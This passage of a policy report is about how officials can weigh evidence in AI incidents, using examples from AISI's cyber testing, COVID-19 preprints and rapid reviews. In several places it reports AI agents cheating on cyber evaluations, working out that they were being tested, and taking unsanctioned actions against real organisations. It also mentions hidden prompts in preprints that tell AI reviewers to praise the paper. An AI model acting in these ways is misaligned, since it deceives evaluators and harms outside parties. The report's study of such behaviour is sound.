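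*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's and AISI's results are compatible because nobody was monitoring AISI's network. Together they suggest that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at breaking in but perhaps no better at avoiding notice. A minister deciding how to protect hospitals would need to know both results.

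The press quickly spread AISI's result. Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the NCSC had urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and Constantin covered the same advice in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Such articles all describe AISI's test, so they count as one piece of evidence no matter how many an official reads.

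### How long re-testing takes

AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within about two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, but it had started with early access, so the work may have taken longer. It published the December results in the weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The wait was longer for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had already published a different evaluation of that model on 28 September, so at least 64 days passed between access and the Zero Energy result, though some of that time may have gone into building the simulation.

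Those dates suggest that even a government laboratory that already has the model, staff and computers may need weeks. A laboratory that first had to negotiate access would need longer. Either can save time by reusing an existing test and publishing a provisional result. In July, AISI and CAISI labelled their joint study of the Chinese model Kimi K3 a "preliminary assessment". The study found that the model trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

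### Why models may behave differently in use

A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is in public use. AISI switches off the filters that block cyberattacks, and has allowed internet access in its cyber tests, to measure the most a model can do. The public gets the model with its safeguards on, but safeguards can fail. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts to get around them. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a request will often refuse similar ones.

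The task itself can also provoke bad behaviour. The designers of the test behind the July attack estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to exploit in the required way. METR thought this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. A model given ordinary, achievable tasks might behave much better. But AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. High scores may therefore exaggerate a model's skill unless somebody reads the transcripts to see how it earned them.

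Other features of a test can make a model look less capable than it is. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a criminal who used more tokens might achieve more. Results also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its work. When Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A regulator who had restricted only the top model in the original ranking would have missed most of the danger.

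A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. In April, AISI placed an agent inside a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model is unaware of them, although this does not prove that the agent would have behaved better or worse because of what it knew.

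Officials can learn more by watching models in use. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes a project to use frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. This kind of evidence is slower to collect and harder to compare between models, but it comes from real systems.

### Stating confidence

Experts often write that they "cannot rule out" a danger. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help. The warning was useful, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 2% or 60%.

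UK intelligence analysts avoid this problem by giving some words fixed probability ranges. "Likely" means roughly 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. In the hospital example, one report would make the claim "likely". A second report would raise that to "almost certain" if it were independent, but not if it came from the same logs.

Analysts also state separately how good their evidence is. A minister may act differently on a 70% estimate based on months of testing than on one based on a single phone call. In August, a note on the July attack might have read: "It is highly likely that the agents mainly wanted to fool the scorer. Our confidence is moderate, because AI analysts did most of the reading." The probability here is invented, but the format shows what the experts believe and what could be wrong with the evidence.

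AISI worded its April findings on Mythos Preview carefully. It wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Readers could see from this wording what AISI had tested, and the findings were still correct when later models did better.

Experts can still be wrong about how long a finding will last. AISI had expected its hardest simulation to hold out "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

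### Dated corrections

AISI's estimates of progress show why a finding needs a date. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that a newer version of Mythos had passed all of AISI's simulations at the time, so the failure on industrial equipment was soon out of date.

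Booz Allen handled its revision well. It kept the original report unchanged, added the new tests in a dated addendum and stated that the new rankings replaced the old ones where noted. Readers can see what the company believed at each point and what changed. If it had quietly edited the original, an official who had acted on the old ranking would have found it hard to explain that decision.

A correction also has to reach the people who used the earlier version. The attorneys general repeated OpenAI's first explanation of the attack in their letter, and METR published its own explanation 23 days later. If each version of a finding came with a list of the officials who had received it, whoever corrected the finding could write to them the same day.

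## Preprints and open access: publishing before peer review

When researchers publish before peer review, anyone can check their work, so officials do not have to find every mistake themselves. However, a minister may act on the work before anyone has checked it. Researchers published this way on an unprecedented scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, with both good and bad results.

### Early, free and checkable

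A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before other experts have reviewed it for a journal. Open access means that anyone can read a paper without paying, and open data means that anyone can re-analyse the data behind it. A preprint can be open access without open data, in which case readers cannot check its results against the data.

| Publication | Before peer review? | Free to read? | Open to re-analysis? |
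|---|---|---|---|
| First coronavirus genome, January 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgisphere paper in *The Lancet*, May 2020 | No | Yes | No |
| Preprint on dexamethasone, June 2020 | Yes | Yes | On request |
| METR and Redwood's report, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The UK's chief medical officers and scientific advisers write in Chapter 3 of their technical report on the COVID-19 pandemic that the early, open release of the virus's genome was essential to the first tests and the initial work on vaccines.

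### How COVID-19 research came out

Biomedical journals usually take more than five months to publish a paper. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* cites a finding that 93% of studies about the 2003 SARS outbreak appeared after it had ended.

COVID-19 research came out much faster. *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* counts 16,000 publications by the end of April 2020, of which more than 6,000 were preprints. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted over 125,000 articles within ten months of the first confirmed case, including more than 30,000 preprints. By these counts, the share of preprints fell from over a third to about a quarter.

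Journals also sped up, accepting COVID-19 papers a median of six days after submission early in the pandemic. Even so, COVID-19 preprints that reached a journal typically appeared about two months before the journal version. Fraser and colleagues found a median gap of 68 days, compared with 116 days for preprints on other subjects. *Open science saves lives* points out that preprints also let other teams see that a project is under way, so they can avoid repeating it.

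According to *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*, only about 2–7% of COVID-19 journal articles from 2020 to 2023 had appeared as preprints first. Given the number of preprints, this suggests that many of them never reached a journal, although databases also miss some links between preprints and their journal versions.

Few preprints received a public review. medRxiv, the main medical server, screened submissions for plagiarism and for claims that could endanger health, but did not judge whether the findings were right. Readers could post criticism, but usually nobody did. An official who found no objections to a preprint could not tell whether experts had approved of it or had never read it.

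### Dexamethasone: acting before the paper

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. The RECOVERY trial, led by the University of Oxford, assigned 2,104 hospital patients with COVID-19 to the drug and compared them with 4,321 given usual care. According to the preprint, 29.0% of ventilated patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 40.7% of those given usual care. Doctors could therefore save about one life for every eight or nine ventilated patients they treated.

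| Date in 2020 | Days from announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | −89 | The trial enrols its first patient |
| 8 June | −8 | The trial stops enrolling patients for dexamethasone |
| 16 June | 0 | The researchers announce the result in a press release, and the UK's chief medical officers recommend the drug |
| 22 June | 6 | The researchers post a preprint |
| 25 June | 9 | The US treatment guidelines panel recommends the drug |
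| 17 July | 31 | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the peer-reviewed report |
| 2 September | 78 | The World Health Organization (WHO) issues its guideline |

British patients got dexamethasone a month before the peer-reviewed report appeared. The preprint came out six days after the British decision to use the drug, too late to speed it up, but it gave doctors in other countries the figures they needed. It also contained a warning that people who read only the headlines could easily miss. Among patients who did not need oxygen, 17.0% of those given the drug died, compared with 13.2% of those who were not. The difference could have been due to chance, but it was a good reason not to give dexamethasone to every patient.

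On the day of the announcement, the American surgeon Atul Gawande objected that researchers should not promote results by press release without releasing the paper. This is a sound rule, and the researchers could have followed it by waiting six days. But the result deserved more trust than most early findings because the trial was large, assigned patients at random, and measured deaths, which are hard to miscount.

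Most of the speed came from decisions made months earlier. On 1 April the chief medical officers had asked hospitals to enrol patients in priority trials and to stop prescribing unproven drugs outside them. *Chapter 3* reports that some hospitals recruited 60% of eligible patients even at the peak of the first wave. In many other countries, small trials competed for patients and none could produce a definite result in a reasonable time.

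### Surgisphere: wrong before and after peer review

Surgisphere, a small US company, said it held patient records from hundreds of hospitals. In April 2020 its founder and several colleagues posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. Peru added the drug to its treatment guidelines in May, and in June *Science* magazine reported that the preprint had led officials in Latin America to authorise it. Large trials later showed that ivermectin did not work against COVID-19.

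On 22 May *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed paper that also used Surgisphere's data. It covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and reported that those who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. Three days later, the WHO paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine.

Readers soon noticed that the paper included 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67. The reviewers had missed this discrepancy. Independent auditors asked for the full data, but Surgisphere refused, citing its agreements with hospitals. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publishing it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper the same day.

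On 5 June, the RECOVERY trial's investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine had not helped their patients, so the retracted paper's advice against using it was right. The paper did harm because it interrupted trials that could properly test whether the drug worked.

Another ivermectin study suggests that open data might have exposed Surgisphere sooner. In November 2020, researchers in Egypt posted a preprint reporting a large fall in deaths. Jack Lawrence, a student in London, managed to open the data file and found patients who had died before the study's stated start date. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021, after other researchers had included it in their evidence summaries.

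### What peer review caught

Reviewers usually see a paper but not the raw data, so they can spot a poor comparison or an exaggerated conclusion but are unlikely to detect invented patients. *The Lancet* responded to the scandal by requiring more than one author of each paper to have accessed and verified the data.

Peer review improves papers but usually doesn't change their main conclusions. In a 2022 study in *PLOS Biology*, Brierley and colleagues compared preprints with their published journal versions. The main conclusions stayed essentially the same in about 83% of the COVID-19 papers and 93% of the others. The study included only papers that a journal had accepted, so it didn't measure the reliability of other preprints.

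A minister could therefore judge a study better by how it was designed and whether anyone without a stake in it had seen the data than by whether it was peer reviewed. On both counts, the dexamethasone press release was stronger evidence than the *Lancet* paper.

### When the decisive data stays private

AI researchers already commonly post a preprint when they submit a paper to a conference, and developers announce results in their own reports and blog posts. No journal reviewed Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's 37-page technical report or METR and Redwood's investigation before publication. Preprints could not have made any of them available sooner, because the delay came from finding, reading and redacting the records.

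These reports can also leave out what a reader most needs. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size or the contents of its training data. Although that data certainly exists, outside readers cannot inspect it, much like the reviewers of the Surgisphere paper.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit by a US nonprofit, is more favourable, praising the reports on the July attack because the public received detailed accounts from both the company and outside evaluators within about six weeks. This was fast by the standards of most industries. But the public did not receive the roughly 1,300 transcripts behind the findings, so outsiders could check the reasoning but not the facts.

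Early publication can still help. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face the next day, before either company knew that they were describing the same agents. Outsiders can also compare a published account with what they know independently, as readers did with the Australian deaths. If investigators publish their methods, other teams can try them on open-weight models without waiting for the developer's permission.

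A developer could also publish hashes of its logs on the first day. The hashes would reveal nothing about the logs' contents, but they would let investigators who received the logs weeks later confirm that nobody had edited them in the meantime.

### More papers than reviewers can read

Officials and their advisers also have more to sort through than they did in 2020. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped write about 22% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's figures are probably higher.

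Reviewers also use AI. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had estimated that 21% of the reviews for another large conference, ICLR, were written entirely by AI. If the same model helps to write a paper and then reviews it, the review may repeat the paper's mistakes, as METR's second AI analyst repeated the first one's mistakes when checking its work.

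Since October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv has accepted survey articles and opinion papers only after peer review, because it was receiving too many written by AI. The restriction does not apply to ordinary research papers, which would matter most in an incident.

AI assistance does not make a paper wrong, and it helps many good researchers write more clearly. But it also lets careless papers read well, so readers can no longer recognise them by their writing. In the first week of an incident, an adviser may face dozens of fluent papers about the model involved and need somebody to sort and summarise them.

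### Details that help attackers

A paper that explains an attack in enough detail for others to check it may also let others repeat it. Biologists faced this problem in December 2011, when a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to omit the methods from two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised versions, and both journals published them. One difficulty with omitting the methods was that officials had no practical way to send them only to the scientists and health authorities who needed them.

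Security researchers routinely tell a software vendor about a flaw first, then publish the details once the vendor has fixed it or after a deadline, often 90 days. On 6 July, OpenAI told the vendor about the flaw its agents had exploited. Waiting 90 days to publish would be dangerous during an attack, though, because other possible victims need to protect themselves at once.

Withholding details also delays attackers less than it used to. AISI's tests in December 2026 showed that the strongest models could break into a hardened network without being told where its weaknesses were. Attackers with such a model may soon find a flaw on their own, while hospitals that use the software may not know to look for one.

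The middle course is to send different versions to different readers. Cybersecurity teams already label documents by how far the recipient may pass them on, using a scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol. Its red label restricts a document to named individuals, and its clear label allows anyone to publish it. In an AI incident, the versions might look like this:

| Reader | What they would get | When |
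|---|---|---|
| The software's vendor and government testers | The full method of attack and the relevant transcripts | Immediately |
| Hospitals, banks and other likely targets | Signs of an attack and ways to block it | Within a day |
| The public and other researchers | What happened, who was affected and what is still unknown | Within days, with technical details after the repair |

When a document's circulation is limited, fewer people look for mistakes. In the Surgisphere case, ordinary readers whom no editor would have thought to put on a list noticed the problem. Whoever restricts a document should therefore publish the reason and a date for reviewing the decision. It also helps if outsiders know who is on the list, so they know where to send relevant findings.

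### The unpublished US framework

The US government has given outsiders much less information. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models. Developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model, and selected "trusted partners" could also use it early. The order made the tests and the threshold for including a model classified, but not the framework itself.

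On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but it would not reveal the contents. An official told reporters that the White House would not "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details and that the White House declined to comment.

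Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publicly release its AI model evaluation framework "baffling". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked for the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that administration officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) to pause its public reports on models.

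The government gave formal reasons only after Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential deliberations |
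| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Confidential deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential customer lists |

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But the exemption it cited covers only classified information, and in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The two positions are compatible only if the government later classified all or part of the document. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the dispute.

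There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to stay just below the threshold, and attackers could use a list of trusted partners to find out which companies hold an unreleased model. But the executive order already protects the tests and the threshold, and the government could remove the partners' names, so neither reason explains why outsiders cannot read the rules on how a review works.

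The secrecy could slow the response to an incident. Trusted partners may have used a model for weeks before its release, so they would be among the few people outside the developer who know how it behaves. But an official in another country would not know whom to call. Protect Democracy adds that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government's review covers the kind of failure that occurred in July.

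In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the kind of early access it had to Claude Mythos Preview. The British government did not reply when Axios asked about early access for foreign governments.

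## Rapid reviews: summarising research in days

A minister who has to act this week cannot read forty papers, even if all of them are free. Somebody has to find the relevant ones, discount the unreliable ones and explain what the rest show as a whole. The standard method for this in medical research is the systematic review, which has a shortened version for urgent decisions called the rapid review. Governments relied on rapid reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic, so there is good evidence on how long they take and how often their conclusions are misleading.

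### What a rapid review shortens

In a systematic review, researchers try to find all the studies on a question and judge them by rules they set in advance. They first write a protocol that defines the question, usually by naming a population, an intervention, a comparison and the outcomes that matter. They then search several databases. Two people separately decide which studies qualify, first from titles and abstracts and then from the full papers. The reviewers extract the results, rate each study for bias and combine the findings. If the studies are similar enough, they pool the results in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise studies.

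All this takes an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, according to figures cited in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019). A rapid review keeps the steps but shortens some of them. Most of the shortcuts below are accepted in *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit, 2026), a tutorial from a methods group at Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous medical reviews.

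| Step | Full review | Common shortcut | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Broad, with many outcomes | Narrow, with at most seven main outcomes | Nobody looks for a harm that turns out to matter |
| Search | Many databases and unpublished work | Two databases, often with limits on date or language | Relevant studies never turn up |
| Selection | Two people screen everything | Two people screen a fifth, then one continues alone | A single reader discards a key study |
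| Data extraction | Two people copy out the results separately | One person copies, another checks | Wrong numbers get through |
| Quality rating | Two people rate each study | One person rates, another checks | A weak study counts as a strong one |
| Synthesis | A pooled estimate where possible | A written summary | Readers learn the direction of an effect but not its size |

Marshall and colleagues tested how some shortcuts affect reviews by recalculating the main results of 2,512 Cochrane reviews with studies left out. Searching only PubMed, a free database of medical research, had the smallest effect. It changed the result by at least 20%, or lost it altogether, in about 10% of the reviews. Ignoring everything older than five years was much worse, because it left 48% of the reviews with no studies.

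Using one screener instead of two saves about 60% of the screening time, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. The same paper cites a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%.

A rapid review can become a living review, which researchers keep updating as new studies appear. In an expert briefing, a specialist answers from what they already know, without a systematic search. This can take an hour and may include unpublished information, but the official cannot tell which studies the expert forgot. Rapid reviewers record where they searched and what they excluded, so someone else can find the gaps.

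### The Canadian and Welsh services

Canada's National Collaborating Centre for Methods and Tools usually finished a rapid review within two weeks. The quickest took five working days and the most complex three or four weeks. The centre answered more than 31 questions between May 2020 and July 2021 and completed 32 updates, as Neil-Sztramko, Belita and colleagues (2021) report in *Methods to support evidence-informed decision-making in the midst of COVID-19*. As demand grew, it moved 60% of its staff resources to this work.

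After the team discovered that it had duplicated other groups' work, it began each review by checking whether somebody had already answered the question. It also stopped judging evidence by the number of high-quality studies, because even well-conducted case reports are weak evidence. Officials asked for a summary of the main points at the front, which the earliest reviews had lacked.

The centre's review of how the virus spread in schools and daycares became a living review, with 16 updates by April 2021. People viewed it more than 7,700 times, but Neil-Sztramko and colleagues had only informal feedback on whether it changed any decisions and were still planning a proper evaluation.

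The Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre, which the Welsh Government funded from March 2021 to March 2023, kept better records of its influence. *Knowledge mobilisation of rapid evidence reviews to inform health and social care* (Gal, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the centre received 223 questions, accepted 58 and produced 51 reviews. It accepted only questions whose answers could inform a particular plan or decision. It delivered each of its 35 full-length rapid reviews within three months and each of its 16 shorter products within two.

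People who asked a question, or their representatives, had to attend at least three online meetings: the first to narrow the question, the second a week later to discuss early findings, and the last to work out what the results meant for policy. The centre turned down questions if nobody could commit the time. It also gave officials the finished reports before publication, because even a three-day delay was often too long.

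In one urgent case, the centre took a week to summarise the evidence on using ozone machines to disinfect classrooms. The summary went into advice to ministers and influenced the Welsh Government's decision to use carbon dioxide monitors instead. Lewis, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders*, warn that these one-week summaries rely mainly on titles and abstracts and do not assess the quality of the studies. Such a summary may justify holding back an unproven product, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that it is safe.

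Welsh Government advice and reports cited 21 of the centre's 51 reviews. This is good evidence that advisers read them, though officials can also cite a review to support a decision they have already made. All 21 people who answered the centre's survey were satisfied with how it had worked with them, but 23 others did not reply. One respondent particularly liked the section on how strong the evidence was, and commented that "we often get evidence presented as gospel".

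### How often rapid and full reviews disagree

Several researchers have compared the conclusions of rapid and full reviews. In the table below, the Scottish figures come from *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* and the second row from *A scoping review of rapid review methods*. Marshall and colleagues cite the next two comparisons. The last comes from *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues, 2020).

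| Comparison | How often the conclusions differed |
|---|---|
| Rapid Scottish assessments of treatments and full ones by NICE, England's equivalent body | 1 of 21 |
| Rapid reviews and their own final, peer-reviewed versions | 1 of 6 |
| Pairs of rapid and full reviews on the same question | 2 important differences in 16 pairs |
| Cochrane reviews repeated with shorter searches | 8–27%, depending on the search |
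| Nine rapid reviews and the three Cochrane reviews they imitated | 2 of 9 |

Marshall and colleagues also cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, who would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a rapid review. Only some of the methods in the table meet that standard. In one of the 16 pairs, the fault was in the full review, which had left out a key study.

Whether a rapid review reaches the same conclusion as a full one depends heavily on the type of question. Affengruber and colleagues had three people separately carry out a rapid review on each of three topics. Two of the topics were cancer treatments, and all six of those reviews reached the same conclusion as the corresponding Cochrane review. The third topic was whether giving poor people cash improves their health. Each reviewer found fewer than half of the 21 relevant studies, partly because many were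 not in PubMed, and only one found enough to reach the Cochrane conclusion.

The other two had too little evidence to reach any conclusion. Marshall and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their simulations, where shortcuts most often turned a statistically significant result into a non-significant one. A hurried review is therefore especially likely to make a real effect look unproven. In an AI incident, an official could easily take a review that found no good evidence of danger to mean that there is no danger.

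### Lessons from border controls and school measures

Reviews of public health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic are a better guide for AI incidents than reviews of drugs, because the evidence on those measures was also new, varied and changing. *Lessons learnt* (Rehfuess, Burns and colleagues, 2022) describes several such reviews, mainly of travel restrictions and measures in schools. The first took ten days in April 2020. Those in mid-2020 took two to four weeks, and later ones took three to six months.

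They distinguish an "emergency mode" of days or weeks from a "rapid mode" of months, and point out that most guidance is written for the rapid mode. Their reviews often took as many working hours as ordinary ones, but teams of up to 23 authors completed them in less time. Shortcuts saved little work. For example, screening studies less carefully led to problems later in the review.

The team also had to decide what to do when there were hardly any good studies. Nobody had run a randomised trial of school measures, and under Cochrane's usual standards their review would have contained just one study. They included mathematical models instead, but these simulated such different scenarios that the team could not pool the results. Most of the reviews offered no clear conclusions for policy.

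Reviewers studying travel restrictions initially used studies of other viruses. They chose viruses that met stated criteria, such as spreading mainly through the air and having no vaccine that could contain an outbreak. They dropped these studies about six months into the pandemic, when there were enough studies of the new virus. Reviewers of AI evidence could similarly use tests of related models. They might accept a test of a different model if it had similar tools and abilities, label it as indirect evidence, and replace it once someone had tested the model involved in the incident.

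### The existing summaries of AI research

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to a full review. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. The report assesses published research and explains where experts disagree, but it does not pool results or recommend particular policies.

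The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The first covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Two weeks after that cutoff, OpenAI announced much better results on several difficult tests with a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about it. His team has since published shorter updates between editions, including two in the autumn of 2025. These resemble a living review, but the team chooses the subjects, so they may not cover what a minister needs to know in an emergency.

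AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, summarises the institute's own tests of more than 30 models since late 2023. Because one organisation ran the tests, the results are easier to compare than those from many laboratories, and they include tests of models that outsiders could not study as deeply. However, readers cannot check most of the underlying data. The findings also go out of date quickly, and by February AISI had already revised its estimate of progress on cyber tasks.

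### Why AI studies are hard to combine

A meta-analysis makes sense only if the studies measure roughly the same thing. A drug has the same chemical formula in every trial, but a developer can update an AI model without changing its name, or withdraw it before anyone repeats the test. Academic papers about a model often appear after its developer has replaced it.

Tests of the same model can differ too, because testers choose which tools the model gets, how long it may work, whether its safeguards are on and what counts as success. For example, an average of AISI's and Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra would describe neither test. Reviewers would do better to present the two results side by side and explain how the tests differed.

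Developers keep some of the most important results private. In medicine, researchers register many trials before starting them, so reviewers can see when a company has run a trial and not published it. AI has no comparable register, so reviewers cannot tell how many unpublished tests a developer has run or whether their results were less favourable.

### A 72-hour review

Suppose a minister had asked on Monday 10 August 2026 whether other companies' models could behave as OpenAI's had in July, and a team of six had until Thursday morning to answer.

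The question is too vague to guide a search. "Behave" could mean escaping from a test, cooperating with other agents or attacking a company. After talking to the minister's office, the team narrows it to: "Has any other developer's model that customers can use today taken unauthorised action against outside people or organisations, and under what conditions?"

| Hours | Work | Check |
|---|---|---|
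| 0–4 | Agree the question and what the minister will use the answer for | Ask government testers whether they have already answered it |
| 4–20 | Search, and send developers written questions with a deadline of hour 44 | See whether the search finds relevant documents the team already knows |
| 20–30 | Select the documents to use | Have two people judge any that could decide the answer |
| 30–48 | Record each model's version, tools and safeguards, the number of runs and who did the test | Have a second person compare every number with the original |
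| 48–60 | Group the evidence and draft the answer | Ask an outside expert to argue for the opposite conclusion |
| 60–72 | Revise the draft and brief the minister | Search again for anything new |

The team would search these sources:

- incident reports from developers, victims and government testers
- system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model
- government evaluations, including unpublished ones if officials can share them
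- preprints and public code from the past year
- developers' replies to the written questions

Most of these are not in any research database, so the team would have to visit developers' and testers' websites one by one. If it had a spare engineer, it could also run a small experiment on an open-weight model. A result obtained in a day would need a clear warning, though.

The most useful document would have been AISI's report on its own incident, then only a few days old, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. The team would still have to check whether customers could use the version of Mythos 5 that AISI had tested, with the same safeguards. If so, the answer might read:

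> Yes, this has happened in at least one case. During a UK government cybersecurity test in July, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations without permission. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of which used an OpenAI model. Confidence is high that this happened, but low about how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the agents had been given hacking tasks. The search found little about most other developers' models, but this does not mean they are safe. The next update is due on 27 August, or sooner if a developer reports a new case.

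The minister could read this in under a minute. The Canadian centre's format would suit the rest, with one page of main points, about three pages of summary and up to 25 pages of evidence for the advisers. An annex should list the developers that had not replied. There might be several, since OpenAI took three weeks to answer Casar's letter that month.

Later events support the sentence about other developers. In September and October, OpenAI disclosed further incidents, some of which it had discovered months after they happened. Other companies, too, could have had incidents in August without knowing it. The planned update would also have covered METR and Redwood's report of 26 August, which changed the explanation of why OpenAI's agents had attacked. A minister who thought other models were safe because their tests contained no answers worth stealing would have needed to know this.

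### Using AI to search and screen

AI can now do much of the screening. In a 2025 preprint, Cao and colleagues reported that their system, otto-SR, found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. They used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. They were testing their own system, so independent tests are useful too.

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) tested three models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 each found between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies and cut the amount people had to read by at least 60%. Qwen 2.5 often saved more reading but found only 77–89%. The best two models did about as well as the human screeners in the randomised trial, where one person found 87% and two found 97%, although the reviews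 were different. The reviews also had few eligible studies, so each missed study has a large effect on the percentage. In a review with 20 eligible studies, a model that finds 90% has missed two.

These figures probably understate what AI can do today. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that most published tests used models that are now out of date. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November. Nearly all this research also concerns medicine, where abstracts follow a standard structure. A model might do worse with blog posts, or with system cards that mention a crucial test on page 140.

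A review team can measure how often its AI misses relevant documents by adding some it knows to be relevant to the pile. If the team adds 30 and the AI finds them all, the true miss rate is probably below 10%, the level of risk that policymakers in the survey would accept. With 60 documents and no misses, the limit falls to about 5%. The added documents need to be as varied as the relevant ones already in the pile, or the test will be too easy.

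Garritty and colleagues advise using AI to support reviewers, not replace them, and checking its output. Checking matters most after the screening, because AI analysts can misread what they summarise, as METR's did in August. Authors can also try to manipulate them. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper. In an incident, it would also be sensible not to rely only on a model made by the company under investigation.

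For the minister's question in August, AI could have reduced the ten hours of selection to one or two and helped with the search. The team would then have had more time to check the decisive documents, but it would still have had to wait for the developers' replies.

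## Secondments: moving experts into government

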